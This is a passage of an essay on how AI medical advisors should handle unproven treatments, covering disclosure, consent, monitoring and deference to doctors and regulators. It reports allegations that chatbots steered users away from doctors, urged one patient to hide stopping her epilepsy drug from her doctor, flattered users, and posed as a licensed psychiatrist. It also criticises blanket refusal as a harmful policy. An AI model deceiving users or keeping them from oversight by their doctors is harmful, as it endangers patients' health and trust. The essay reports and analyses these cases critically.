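In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive in California. He had asked GPT-4o about his chronic health problems for about a year. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Winters Complaint* (2026), he uploaded X-rays and laboratory results, and the chatbot diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure. It allegedly wrote him a recovery plan, reassured him about symptoms such as dizziness and tenderness in the groin, and convinced him that seeing a doctor was unnecessary and might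 kill him. In July 2025 a large blood clot reached his lungs. The complaint says his doctors blamed the clot on long immobility from following the chatbot's advice.

These are allegations. OpenAI says its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. Winters claims, among other things, that the product was defective and that OpenAI practised medicine without a licence. He wants the court to order OpenAI to make the chatbot refuse all diagnosis and treatment. Such an order might have protected him, but if the court defined treatment broadly, it could also stop an advisor from telling the woman with pancreatic cancer how expanded access works.

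Another suit concerns the lack of follow-up more directly. In *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, Ward (2026) reports that Bowen Wan, aged 31, took 400 milligrams a day of the epilepsy drug lamotrigine and worried that it affected her speech. Her parents allege that GPT-4o gave her a plan to stop taking it over about 25 days, advised her not to tell her doctor, and praised her for declining a blood test. She died in February 2026 of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. No court has tested the claim that stopping the drug contributed to her death. OpenAI says she used an older version that is no longer available.

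Lamotrigine's label recommends reducing the dose over at least two weeks, so the alleged plan was not unusually fast. If the allegations are true, the more serious fault was keeping her doctor from finding out. Her doctor could have measured the drug in her blood, asked about seizures, and offered a different drug to protect her while she stopped lamotrigine.

So far legislators and officials have mostly restricted what AI systems may claim to be. *California AB 489* (AGORA, 2025), in force since January 2026, forbids AI products to imply that a licensed professional is providing their advice, but it doesn't forbid the advice itself. In May 2026 Pennsylvania's medical board sued the company behind Character.AI over a chatbot that allegedly called itself a psychiatrist and gave an invented licence number. The company says that its characters are fictional and that it tells users so.

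Only humans can hold a licence to practise medicine in California, according to an advisory from the state's attorney general quoted by Alston & Bird (2026). Delaware now bars any "nonhuman entity" from practising medicine, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Cooley adds that the FDA could treat a chatbot as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment, regardless of any disclaimers. *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* (Pitts, Bartnick and colleagues, 2026) reports that, from January 2027, Californian clinics and hospitals that use AI to support clinical decisions must take reasonable steps to keep a licensed provider's judgment independent.

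Cooley advises companies to separate general education from anything that looks like clinical advice, such as asking about symptoms. This is sensible legal advice, but it could make the medical advice worse. In both the Oxford study and the bromide case, the chatbot's failure to ask questions was part of the problem. If a company stops its product from asking the woman about her liver so that the product looks less like a doctor, the product is more likely to harm her.

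### Shared errors

Suppose 10,000 patients with the same disease each ask a different doctor whether to take a drug, and each doctor has a one in five chance of being wrong. If the doctors' mistakes are independent, about 2,000 patients will get the wrong answer, and the number will almost always be between 1,900 and 2,100. If all 10,000 instead ask one AI model that gives everyone the same answer and also has a one in five chance of being wrong, there is a four in five chance that nobody gets the wrong answer and a one in five chance that all 10,000 do.

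The average number of errors is 2,000 in both cases. A patient deciding whom to ask has no reason to care about the difference and should ask whoever is more likely to be right. But the difference matters a lot to a health authority, which has to cope with the worst case. If everyone asks for the same drug in the same week, it may run out, as hydroxychloroquine did for people with lupus.

Shared errors are also harder to notice. When doctors disagree, a patient who gets a second opinion may discover that the first was doubtful. If each doctor has a 20% chance of being wrong, asking three independent doctors and following the majority lowers her chance of a wrong answer to about 10%. If all three consulted the same model and repeat its answer, her chance stays at 20%. Asking a different company's model might help, but only if the two models make different mistakes, which she can't tell from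 each model's error rate.

The example oversimplifies both doctors and AI. Doctors read the same journals and attend the same conferences, which is partly why so many of them recommended bone marrow transplants for breast cancer. Yun's results also show that one model can give different answers to the same question. But even a modest tendency to make the same mistakes makes very bad outcomes much more likely. In the example, the number of wrong answers from independent doctors has a standard deviation (a measure of how far it typically differs from 2,000) of 40. If the correlation between any two patients' errors were only 0.1, the standard deviation would be about 1,265.

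One advantage of an error shared by every copy of an AI advisor is that the company can correct it everywhere at once, whereas persuading 10,000 doctors to change their minds can take years.

### Does an AI's advice work as a policy?

These differences suggest an argument for treating an AI advisor's recommendations more strictly than a doctor's:

1. A doctor may give an unproven treatment without the review that research requires, because a responsible clinician is judging what is best for a patient she knows.
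2. An AI advisor gives nearly the same advice to everyone who describes the same situation.
3. Its recommendation therefore works as a policy for all of those people, whatever the conversation feels like to each of them.
4. Policies on the use of unproven treatments need review and monitoring.
5. So an AI advisor's recommendations of unproven treatments need review and monitoring.

The cancer drug shows why the third step matters. Suppose that 1,000 patients like the woman follow the same recommendation and get the drug. On the figures used earlier, about 125 of them would have lived another year without it. With it, about 325 will if it works as hoped, and about 25 will if it does more harm than good. A doctor who recommends the drug to one patient risks far less, and another doctor may recommend against it. Whoever decides what the advisor should tell such patients is in much the same position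 as the ministry, but may not realize that they are making policy.

The first step is weaker as history than as ethics, since the National Commission left medical practice alone partly for political reasons. Still, a doctor's knowledge of her patient and responsibility for the outcome are the best reasons to trust her with an untested treatment, and an AI advisor in a chat has much less of both. Anyone who thinks even doctors have too much freedom to use such treatments will find the argument stronger.

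The second step is false if "nearly the same" means that the answers always agree. In Yun's test, about one in four pairs of answers disagreed even though the question and the evidence were identical. But an advisor that recommends a drug to three out of four identical patients is still following a policy, though a strange one, because nothing about the patients explains who gets which advice. Kouzy's results suggest a worse policy, in which the advisor is more favourable to unproven treatments when the user already favours them.

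Textbooks and treatment guidelines also give everyone the same advice, and the comparison supports having outside experts review how an AI advisor answers common questions about unproven treatments. Textbooks don't go to an ethics board, and an advisor's answers shouldn't either, because a committee designed to protect research participants is the wrong body to approve them and could never keep up with them. But guidelines do get reviewed. A panel of experts usually writes them and publishes them with reasons and a date, so that other experts can object. An AI company can change its advisor's answers overnight, and outsiders see only the conversations that users choose to share.

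A human also usually has to agree before anyone gets the treatment. The woman needs the agreement of her oncologist, the company, the FDA and a member of an ethics board. In the outbreak ward, the clinician makes the decision. In these cases the advisor's recommendation is one opinion among several, and there is less need for separate review. This protection is much weaker for the ministry's pill, which many people may already have at home, and it didn't exist for sodium bromide. It also weakens if prescribers start to accept the advisor's view by default, as a tired doctor may do at three in the morning with no specialist to call.

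A more hopeful objection is that AI may eventually fit advice to the individual better than doctors do. An advisor could consider a patient's genes, her other drugs, every published trial and what she wants from the next four months, while a doctor with a 15-minute appointment relies on a rule of thumb. Fewer patients would then get the same recommendation. But the advisor would still be following a rule, and a very detailed rule is harder to check because few patients match each version of it closely enough for anyone to compare their results. The objection does show that reviewers should compare the advisor with the advice people would otherwise get. Comparing it with an ideal physician who has unlimited time would judge the advisor unfairly and be bad for patients.

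The argument would do the most harm if companies used it to justify saying nothing until a review was complete. Refusal is also a policy that affects every doctor who asks. In the spring of 2020, an advisor that declined to discuss any unproven treatment would have withheld the Spanish trial of dexamethasone from doctors asking about ventilated patients. Refusal is attractive to a company because nobody would trace the resulting deaths to its advisor, but that does not make it better for patients. Reviewers should therefore examine refusals as closely as recommendations. During the review, the advisor can still describe the evidence accurately, and it can give a view on a particular case when a doctor has to decide by morning.

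With these changes, the argument justifies reviewing the pattern of an advisor's answers, with more scrutiny when people can get the treatment without a prescriber. It doesn't justify prior approval of each conversation or a general ban on recommendations. Of the three treatments, the pill deserves the most attention because millions of people might ask about it and could take it without seeing a prescriber.

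### What monitoring could look like

A company can do much of the checking before release. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) is an audit of 41 models on 19 mental health cases, each written as if a clinician, a caregiver or the patient were asking. A company could test its advisor on unproven treatments in the same way, presenting each case a hundred times in hopeful, doubtful and neutral wording. If the advisor recommends the cancer drug in 60 of the hopeful conversations and 20 of the doubtful ones, the wording is influencing its recommendation too much, whichever answer is correct.

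After releasing the advisor, the company needs to learn what happened to the people who used it. The advisor could ask users who discuss an unproven treatment whether it may contact them again in four weeks, then record what it advised, what they did and how they are. Doctors treating someone like the man with bromide poisoning could then see the conversation, if the patient agreed. Because the records would have no comparison group, they would be most useful for spotting harm. If 300 people who took a drug report back and none has had liver failure, the true rate is probably below 1%.

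That estimate assumes that the people who answer are typical, but it leaves out those who died. The US government received very few of the reports on hydroxychloroquine that doctors were required to send, and an AI company relying on volunteers may do no better. A company that collected the records to find out whether a treatment works would be doing research under the *Belmont Report*'s definitions, and should get consent and a review board's approval first. Even if it only keeps the records, it should get clear permission, since some users will have told the advisor things that they haven't told their families.

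Doctors would learn much more if the advisor sent people to trials. Whenever someone asks about an unproven treatment, the advisor can first check for an open trial that might accept them, then discuss other ways to get the drug. If 5,000 infected people ask about the ministry's pill and one in five joins the trial for patients at home, the trial gains 1,000 participants. The company can count how often its advisor mentions a suitable trial, which is easier than judging whether its advice was right.

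The company also has to change the advice quickly when the evidence changes. A model that relies only on its training data will keep giving outdated answers, so the company needs to give it current sources and make someone responsible for watching the important trials. When the RECOVERY investigators announced their dexamethasone result, a company could have updated its advisor for every user within hours. But a bad update reaches everyone just as fast. OpenAI withdrew an update in April 2025 after finding that it made ChatGPT too eager to agree with users, according to ArentFox Schiff.

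Changing an AI advisor's future answers doesn't help people who have already acted on the old ones. If a trial shows that a pill the advisor recommended disturbs the heart's rhythm, someone who asked about it two weeks ago may still be taking it. A doctor's office would call that patient, but an AI advisor can send a message only if the company kept a record of the advice and the user agreed to be contacted.

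## What the advisor should disclose

The woman with pancreatic cancer must give informed consent before her oncologist can treat her with the unapproved drug. By then she may already have made up her mind while talking to an AI advisor, and if the advisor played down the liver damage, a consent form probably won't correct that impression. Most of what ethicists have worked out about what doctors should tell patients applies to the advisor too, even though it isn't treating her and doesn't need her consent.

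According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, consent is valid when a patient who is capable of deciding has heard the relevant facts, understands them and agrees voluntarily. The ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose list of elements appears in Encyclopedia.com's *Informed Consent*, also include the doctor's recommendation, separate from the disclosure of facts. An AI advisor should also separate its recommendation from the facts, so that a patient can reject the recommendation and still use the facts.

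A dying patient can agree voluntarily to a treatment even when her only alternative is death. Otherwise, nobody could validly agree to an unpleasant drug that was their one chance of survival, which would be absurd. Her desperation is a reason to explain things carefully. An advisor will find it harder to judge from a chat whether a patient has the capacity to consent. The man in the outbreak ward may be delirious, so the clinician has to check at the bedside.

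Courts have used three standards for how much a doctor must disclose: what doctors customarily say, what a reasonable patient would want to know, and what this particular patient would want to know. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* gives the example of a professional violinist considering a drug that can damage the nerves in the fingertips. Most patients might accept that risk without much thought, but the damage could end the violinist's career. An advisor can meet the third standard more easily than a busy doctor because it has time to ask people what they care about.

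Philosophers disagree about whether disclosure is enough for valid consent. On the standard view, consent is invalid if the patient didn't understand what the doctor had to disclose. In *Informed Consent*, Millum and Bromwich distinguish what a doctor must disclose from what a patient must understand. The advisor doesn't have to settle this, since it can ask the patient to say in her own words what might happen if she takes the drug, and explain again if she leaves something out.

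### When nobody knows the risks

Some risks are known, because researchers have measured them in thousands of people. The risk that the cancer drug will damage her liver is only an estimate. Two of the 30 people in the trial had serious damage, which is about 7%, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 22%. The drug may also have unknown risks that such a small trial didn't reveal.

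The patient can still give informed consent when side effects are unknown. Ethicists generally accept consent if doctors don't know the side effects only because research is at an early stage, but she needs to understand that nobody knows them. It is different if the company has seen a third case of liver damage and not disclosed it, because then somebody could have told her. The advisor can't tell from published papers whether a company has withheld something, so it should always say "I found no reports of heart problems" rather than "it doesn't cause heart problems".

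With the antibody, almost every risk to humans is unknown, and the advisor would mislead the clinician by giving any percentage for side effects.

### What patients believe about experimental treatment

Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Misconception* recounts how the psychiatrists Paul Appelbaum and Loren Roth and the sociologist Charles Lidz began to study what people in clinical trials understood in the early 1980s. *Clinical Trials and Medical Care* reports that many participants in randomised trials believed the researchers had chosen a drug to suit them personally. This kind of mistake is called therapeutic misconception, and it occurs when a patient thinks a study or experimental treatment is designed around her own benefit.

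Appelbaum, Lidz and Grisso (2004), in *Therapeutic misconception in clinical research*, examined how common therapeutic misconception is. *Assessment of Therapeutic Misconception in Older Schizophrenia Patients With a Brief Instrument* reports that, of the 225 people they interviewed in 44 studies, 31% had mistaken ideas about how far researchers would tailor the treatment to them, 51% expected more benefit than was reasonable given how their study worked, and 62% made at least one of these mistakes.

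A better explanation of why trials are designed as they are can reduce therapeutic misconception. Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing therapeutic misconception*, randomly assigned 154 patients to an ordinary consent presentation or to the same presentation after a 12-minute slideshow. The slideshow explained that researchers run a trial because they don't know which treatment is better. They assign treatments by chance, limit doses and conceal who gets what to make the results valid, not to improve the participants' care. On a scale from 10 to 50, the average misconception score was 30.9 without the slideshow and 24.9 with it (the paper's abstract gives 26.4). About 52% of those who saw the slideshow were willing to join a trial, compared with 56% of the others. That difference could easily be chance, but the study was too small to rule out a real drop, and the trials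 it described were hypothetical.

An advisor can use the same explanation when it refers someone to a trial. The explanation is less relevant if the woman gets the drug through expanded access, because then her oncologist really is trying to help her. Her bigger problem is likely to be unrealistic optimism, the belief that she will do better than other people in the same position.

For *Unrealistic Optimism in Early-Phase Oncology Trials* (2011), Jansen, Appelbaum and colleagues asked cancer patients in New York to compare their own chances with those of others in the same trial. According to The ASCO Post's *Unrealistic optimism poses ethical challenges may affect informed consent process*, most thought they were more likely than the others to have their cancer controlled, gain some health benefit and avoid side effects. Patients who understood the trial's purpose were just as prone to this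 optimism. A later study of 171 patients, *The Impact of Unrealistic Optimism on Informed Consent in Early-Phase Oncology Trials*, found the bias on eight of nine questions.

Talking to a specialist doesn't necessarily make patients' expectations more realistic either. Dolly, Kalaitzaki and colleagues (2016), in *A study of motivations and expectations of patients seen in phase 1*, surveyed patients before and after their first visit to a British clinic for phase 1 cancer trials, in which 4 to 20% of patients typically respond to treatment. Before the visit, 43% expected their tumours to shrink. Afterwards, 47% did, and 14% expected a cure. The patients had taken in practical details, since the share who knew they would have to come in every week rose from 50% to 93%.

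Participants in *“If only I had”, patients’ experiences during early oncology trials* saw two possible outcomes: the treatment would help, or they would stay as they were. They left out the possibility that it would make them worse, so an advisor has to state it outright. The advisor can also ask two similar questions, adapted from a study by the psychologist Kevin Weinfurt that Duke Health describes: "How many of 100 people who take this drug will it help?" and "How confident are you that it will help you?" A patient who answers "five" and "very" has understood the odds but doesn't think they apply to her, so repeating them will probably achieve little. In The ASCO Post's *Patient Expectations of Benefit in Early-phase Trials*, Weinfurt suggests leaving the patient's hope alone and making sure that she is planning for every outcome.

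### Numbers, words and an AI's confidence

Experts often worry that people will stop trusting them if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this on 1,122 people. Some read only an estimate, for instance that 1,484,000 people in Britain were unemployed. Others also read either a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The statement lowered trust in the number by about three quarters of a standard deviation, and the range by about a sixth of one, which could be due to chance.

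This favours ranges over vague words, with some reservations. In a second experiment, doubling the range did not make the number seem more uncertain to readers, so an advisor should explain whether a range is wide. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* describes mixed results elsewhere, including a study in which a range for future COVID-19 deaths reduced trust in scientists. If the estimate is poor, the advisor should not aim to keep people's trust.

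Another problem is that people interpret an AI system's stated confidence differently. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight users. Some took "85% confident" to mean an 85% chance of being right, while others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate, or that the system had already checked its work.

The same researchers then showed 5,151 Americans one chatbot answer each, on gardening, physics or the dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug. The wrong labetalol answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Across the three topics, people rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.77 out of 5 and wrong ones at 3.62. They also rated answers marked as high-confidence at 3.77 and those marked as low-confidence at 3.62, so the label affected their judgment about as much as whether the answer was true. Both effects are small,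 but even a small effect is worrying when the wrong answer is an overdose.

Such labels would be useful if AI systems' stated confidence matched their accuracy. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), when a model should have been uncertain, it expressed certainty 14% of the time if it answered in words and 80% of the time if it rated its confidence as a number. People handle numerical uncertainty better than vague words, so the advisor should still give numbers, but it should take them from outside evidence, such as how often similar drugs succeed, and say where they come from.

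Citing a source is only a partial solution. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can raise trust even when they barely support the claim. In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), the AI's advice made people more confident whichever rhetorical style it used, even when the style didn't make them more accurate. The woman is therefore likely to leave the conversation more confident in her choice, whether or not the choice is better.

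### What to say about an unproven treatment

An advisor discussing an unproven treatment should tell the person:

1. That nobody has shown that the treatment works for this condition.
2. What the best evidence is, what kind of study it comes from, and how many people took part.
3. How likely the treatment is to help, as a number or range, with the basis for it.
4. The main harms, including the chance that it makes the person worse.
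5. What the person would give up, such as time, money, a standard treatment or a place in a trial.
6. Which trials are open, and what legal routes exist outside them.
7. Which of the advisor's sources make money from the treatment.
8. What the advisor can't check.

The probability is the easiest of these to get wrong. Jonathan Kimmelman and colleagues found that 16.2% of patients in phase 2 cancer trials received a treatment that the FDA later approved, according to Healio's *1 in 6 patients in phase 2 cancer trials receive therapies* (2025). That is slightly higher than the share of drugs that go from phase 2 to approval, which is 10 to 14%, perhaps because better drugs attract larger trials. But a patient who hears "one in six" may think it is her chance of getting better. Kimmelman points out that even a patient who gets one of these drugs has a 25% chance or less of responding to it,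 so her overall chance is at most about one in 24.

The woman needs to know how likely she is to live another year because of the drug. If a drug that works would raise her chance by 20 percentage points, as assumed earlier, a 10 to 16% probability that it works means that about 2 or 3 in 100 people in her position would live another year because they took it. A 30% probability that it does more harm than good, lowering her chance by 10 points, means that about 3 in 100 would die within the year because they took it.

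### An answer to the patient's request

The advisor could tell her:

"Nobody knows whether this drug helps people with your cancer live longer. In its only trial, which the maker ran, tumours shrank in 3 of 30 people and 2 had serious liver damage. Judging by how often cancer drugs at this stage succeed, perhaps 2 or 3 in 100 people like you would live another year because of it. My guess is that about 3 in 100 would die within the year because of it. Weekly blood tests might halve that risk. If your liver is healthy and you can have those tests, trying the drug is reasonable; otherwise I'd advise against it. It would take up clinic days and might keep you out of another trial. I can't examine you or see the company's unpublished results. I'd ask your oncologist this week which trials might take you and whether the company offers expanded access, since it can refuse. I'd also ask for palliative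 care now, whatever you decide. What matters most to you in the next few months?"

The advisor should first tell the person it is advising what nobody knows about the treatment, so that she doesn't take the three shrunken tumours as proof that it works. It should then give the trial results, presenting the good and the bad in the same form, and tell her that they come from a company that hopes to sell the drug.

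The long sentence about 100 people gives her the odds and their basis. The advisor says "at a guess" because the figure for harm is weaker than the one for benefit, with no record of similar drugs to support it. The advisor uses the blunt phrase "would die within the year" because patients tend to overlook this possibility. The blood tests come next because they change the balance of benefit and harm, cutting deaths from about 3 in 100 to one or two.

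The advisor waits until then to recommend anything, and it makes the recommendation depend on the condition of the patient's liver because her oncologist can check that and the advisor can't. She would give up the clinic days and the place in the trial. The advisor says specifically what it can't do, so she knows whom to ask instead.

The advisor lists trials before expanded access in the questions for the patient's oncologist, and tells her right away that the company can refuse to provide the drug. It mentions palliative care in a separate sentence because she should have it with or without the drug. Her answer to the closing question could change the advice. For example, if her daughter is getting married in three weeks, a drug that may make her ill during the first month is a poor choice.

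The answer leaves out her chance of living a year without the drug, which is about one in eight. She already knows her oncologist's estimate of four months and hasn't asked for more detail, but the advisor should tell her the one-year figure if she asks.

### Should an advisor mention a treatment nobody asked about?

Suppose another woman with the same cancer asks only how to control her pain. She has never heard of the drug, so she can't ask about it. If advisors answer only what people ask, experimental treatments will go mainly to patients with the education and energy to search for them. Most people in her position would probably want to know that such treatments exist, and she may be well enough for a trial this month but not next month. A doctor who asked about ventilator settings in March 2020 would have been glad to hear about the Spanish trial of dexamethasone.

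On the other hand, there are many unproven cancer drugs, and an advisor that names one suggests that it is better than the rest. The patient might take the mention as advice. She might also have decided to stop treatment, after much painful thought, and not want to reopen the question. If the advisor named the drug in thousands of conversations, it could create demand that the maker could not meet.

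The case for speaking up is strongest for trials, because an ethics board has reviewed them and they produce knowledge. The advisor should answer the question about pain first, then ask once whether she would like to hear about trials or experimental treatments, and drop the subject if she says no. Asking may reveal to her that the standard treatments have run out, so the advisor should first find out what her doctors have told her. It should name a particular unproven drug unprompted only if the drug has shown some promise in people, she could get it lawfully, and no proven treatment would serve her better. The herbal mixture does not meet these conditions for the man with a curable lymphoma.

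### May an advisor withhold information?

Suppose farmers give their cattle a stronger version of the ministry's pill, and a man who can't get the human version asks the advisor how much of the cattle version to take. If he measures the dose wrongly, he could poison himself, as some people did with veterinary ivermectin. If the advisor told 10,000 people like him how much to take and one in 100 made a serious mistake, 100 would be poisoned.

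The advisor can refuse to convert the cattle dose into a human one and still tell the man asking everything that bears on whether to take the pill: how weak the evidence is, why the cattle version is dangerous, what poisoning looks like and where the nearest trial is. If the advisor refuses, he can probably find a figure online anyway, from someone who knows less or is selling the product, and he may become convinced that the advisor is hiding a cure. But the converted dose has hardly any use except for taking the cattle version, while the other facts could help him decide against it.

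The risk of false hope is a much weaker reason to withhold information. Under a rule called therapeutic privilege, the law sometimes lets a doctor withhold information that the doctor reasonably believes would harm a patient. That judgment depends on knowing the patient well, which an advisor in a chat seldom does. An advisor that made the same exception for everyone would be hiding the drug from people who could cope with hearing about it.

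It is also unclear how much harm the hope does. *Balancing ethical norms and duties for the introduction of new medicines* notes that unrealistic optimism can lead patients into choices about treatment and the rest of their lives that they wouldn't otherwise make, but that some scholars think it does little damage unless those choices clash with what the patient values. Miller, writing about phase 1 cancer trials, argues that patients who overestimate the benefit can still give valid consent. *Dispositional optimism and therapeutic expectations in early-phase oncology trials* found that high expectations often come from a hopeful temperament. An advisor won't change that temperament by staying silent about one drug. If a woman asks about the drug, the advisor should tell her the odds, then help her plan for the likely case that it fails.

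The advisor also shouldn't leave out bad news to protect the patient's hope. The one respectable argument for doing so is that expecting a side effect can bring it on, which doctors call the nocebo effect. Most philosophers who have considered it accept some withholding when the effect would be severe and unavoidable. This might justify not dwelling on nausea, but not staying silent about liver failure, which doesn't come from expecting it. The advisor can ask how much detail the patient wants about minor side effects, and she may choose none. It should never lie to her, and when it refuses to give someone information, it should say that it is refusing so they can ask someone else.

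### How disclosure fails

Most chatbots carry a line such as "AI can make mistakes". It appears under recipes as well as drug doses, so users have little reason to notice it when it matters. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared this line with cards that explained specific risks and showed examples of bad health answers. Among 500 participants, average trust in AI for health information was 3.13 out of 5 with the standard line and 2.73 with the cards, and it fell further when the cards described risks specific to health.

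Overall, the cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on AI, although confidence rose among participants who knew more about AI and fell among those who disliked effortful thinking. The researchers didn't test whether anyone made better decisions, so the lower trust might just mean that people became warier of good and bad answers alike. Advice to "consult a professional" gives a patient almost no guidance. A specific warning, such as "Ask for a liver blood test before your first dose," is more useful because it gives her a way to address what the advisor doesn't know.

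More disclosure can also be worse. Consent forms that list every serious risk are sometimes too long for patients to take in, and an AI advisor can produce ten pages in a few seconds. The advisor should first give the facts that could change the patient's decision, and provide the rest if the patient asks.

An advisor can also mislead by giving equal space to options with unequal evidence, as in the answers that set herbs beside chemotherapy. The amount of space can mislead even when every source is respectable. If an advisor gives the cancer drug four paragraphs because there is a trial to describe, and palliative care one line because everyone knows what it is, the person asking may conclude that the drug is the serious option. The advisor should say directly which option has better evidence.

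A description can also work as a recommendation even when it omits nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions putting the hopeful news at both the beginning and the end of a prognosis. Words like "promising" have a similar effect, and so does the choice of statistic. About 12 or 13 in 100 patients like her would live another year without the drug, so an advisor could truthfully describe 2 or 3 more survivors in 100 as "a 20% better chance of surviving the year", which most people would find much more persuasive.

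Before release, a company can test whether people mistake the advisor's description of a drug for a recommendation. It could show the description to a few hundred people and ask whether they think it encourages the patient to take the drug. If most say yes and the advisor was only supposed to describe the drug, the company should rewrite the description.

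## Whose judgment the advisor should defer to

An advisor may tell the woman with pancreatic cancer that the drug is a reasonable choice and then learn that her oncologist disagrees. The advisor can decide separately whether to defer to the oncologist in what it believes, in what it says, and in what it helps the woman do.

### Deference in belief, speech and action

An advisor defers in belief when it moves its estimate towards someone else's. It defers in speech when it keeps a disagreement to itself, and in action when it helps with a choice it would not have made.

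Suppose the doctor in the outbreak ward has decided to give the 30-year-old man a dose tonight and thinks the antibody has a 50% chance of working. The advisor puts the chance at about 10%, because treatments with only animal evidence usually fail in humans. The doctor also reports that the man is unlikely to live until morning. The advisor should defer to the doctor about the man's condition, since the doctor has just examined him, but not about the antibody, since the doctor is relying on the same monkey study the advisor has read. It should tell the doctor once that it thinks 50% is too high and explain why. Then, if the law allows the dose and the man or his family has agreed, it should defer to the doctor's decision and help with the infusion and the records as well as it can.

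If the national regulator forbids the dose and the advisor thinks this is a mistake, the advisor may tell the doctor so and help draft an appeal, but it should not help give the dose. If a toxicologist knows the highest safe dose but also proposes treating the four sickest patients without asking them, the advisor should use her figure but refuse to help with her plan.

How far the advisor should move its estimate depends on how much new information the other person's opinion provides. Suppose an outside specialist believes that the antibody works, and specialists like her believe in 60% of the treatments that later succeed and 20% of those that later fail. Her opinion then triples the advisor's odds from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%. A second specialist with the same record would raise it to 50%, but only if he reached his view independently. If he is trusting her judgment, or if both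 are relying on the monkey study that the advisor has already counted, their agreement adds little.

The advisor can let a small disagreement pass, such as 10% versus 12%. But it must not repeat the doctor's 50% to the man's family as its own estimate, because that would be a lie and might lead them to consent.

### What each party knows and may decide

The treating clinician knows the patient's condition and decides which treatments she is willing to give. The oncologist may refuse to apply for a drug she considers too dangerous, and the advisor shouldn't help the patient get around that refusal with a misleading form, though it can help the patient find a second opinion. But the oncologist's view of a rare drug may come from a conference talk two years ago. The advisor should therefore believe her when she reports that the patient's liver is failing, but ask for the study when she reports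 that the drug cures people.

A guideline panel has reviewed and debated the evidence about typical patients. It usually can't dictate anyone's treatment, though a doctor who departs from its advice may have to explain why. The advisor should check the guideline's age and the quality of its evidence, since many recommendations rest on expert opinion alone. The woman has used up the standard treatments that a guideline would list. If the guideline doesn't mention the new drug, the panel has not advised for or against it.

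The regulator decides what companies may sell and which unapproved drugs doctors may use. It may also have confidential safety data, so its refusal on safety grounds is strong evidence against a drug, even if it can't explain the refusal in public. Its permission is much weaker evidence in a drug's favor, because the FDA allows about 99% of requests for single patients.

The patient has authority over her own risks. In the rule pB − qH, which weighs a possible benefit against a possible harm, she decides B, how much another year is worth to her, and H, how bad it would be to spend her last weeks in hospital. If she would accept a large risk of dying sooner for a small chance of seeing her grandchild born, the advisor has no standing to correct her. But p and q are the chances that the drug helps or harms, which don't depend on her wishes. If she is sure that the drug works because a stranger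 online recovered, the advisor should respect her decision to try it but still tell her that the chance is low.

A patient also has authority only over risks to herself. That doesn't entitle her to doses that a trial needs, and taking the ministry's pill doesn't entitle a man with the new virus to go to work.

### Should the advisor defer to official bodies?

Many people would want an AI advisor to follow health authorities whatever its own estimate. The argument goes roughly like this:

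1. Official bodies weigh more evidence than an AI advisor does.
2. Officials answer for their errors, and an AI advisor doesn't.
3. Users can't check an AI advisor's reasoning, so they can't tell when it is right to disagree.
4. People who can't tell good disagreement from bad do better by following the official body.
5. So an AI advisor should adopt the official position and keep any disagreement to itself.

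Official bodies often have more evidence, especially about drugs whose makers have sent them unpublished data. Their advantage is smaller when the evidence is public and new, because an advisor can read a trial on the day it appears, while a committee may not meet for months. In 2020 the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine on weak evidence, its commissioner overstated the benefit of plasma, and WHO advised doctors against routine use of steroids that would have saved some patients on ventilators. In each case, a careful reader of the published papers could have found reasons for doubt.

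But these mistakes are famous, and hardly anyone remembers the useless drugs that regulators rightly refused. An advisor needs to know who is usually right when it disagrees with an official body. In an invented example, the official body answers 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, the advisor answers 930 correctly, and they disagree on 100. The official body must be right on 60 of those 100 and the advisor on 40, so always following the official body is better than always following the advisor.

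The advisor can do better than either policy if it can identify the disagreements in which it is likely to be right. Suppose 30 of the 100 disagreements concern trials published after the official advice, and the advisor is right in 24 of those. If it follows its own judgment on those 30 and the official body's on the other 70, it gets 78 right instead of 60. This works only if it identifies such cases by something others can check, such as a publication date. An advisor that followed its own judgment whenever it was confident might do worse than one that always deferred.

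The point about accountability is partly right. The FDA commissioner apologised within a day for his mistake about plasma, and the agency published its reasons for withdrawing hydroxychloroquine, whereas an AI company can change an answer without telling anyone. But the public tends to blame officials more for approving a drug that kills people than for delaying one that would have saved them, so accountability also pushes officials towards caution. It also matters a lot whom they answer to, because an agency head who can lose her job for contradicting a minister is held accountable for agreeing with the minister rather than for getting the evidence right.

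Users also can't easily check an AI advisor. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* describes a study in which small changes in how people worded their questions often led to very different advice. But most people can't check an agency's reasoning either, and rely on other experts to do it. If an advisor names the trial it relies on and gives the death rates, an oncologist can check its disagreement with the agency in ten minutes. Users' difficulty in checking the advisor is therefore a reason for it to show its evidence rather than hide the disagreement.

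The argument also assumes that an official body has taken a position. Here the official body is the ministry, and it is asking because it doesn't know. The advisor could look up what other governments have done, but they may have been copying one another. When the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine, the material it had included other countries' recommendations of the drug. If governments consult AI advisors and the advisors defer to governments, a country could end up recommending a pill because many others do, even though no one has examined the evidence carefully.

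### When authorities disagree

In March 2020, WHO and the Surviving Sepsis Campaign gave conflicting advice about steroids for COVID-19, so a doctor could not have decided what to do just by following the authorities. An advisor could first have noticed that WHO was advising on patients in general and the campaign on some of those on ventilators, so they were partly answering different questions. It could then have checked the evidence each relied on and found that the best randomised evidence came from ventilated patients.

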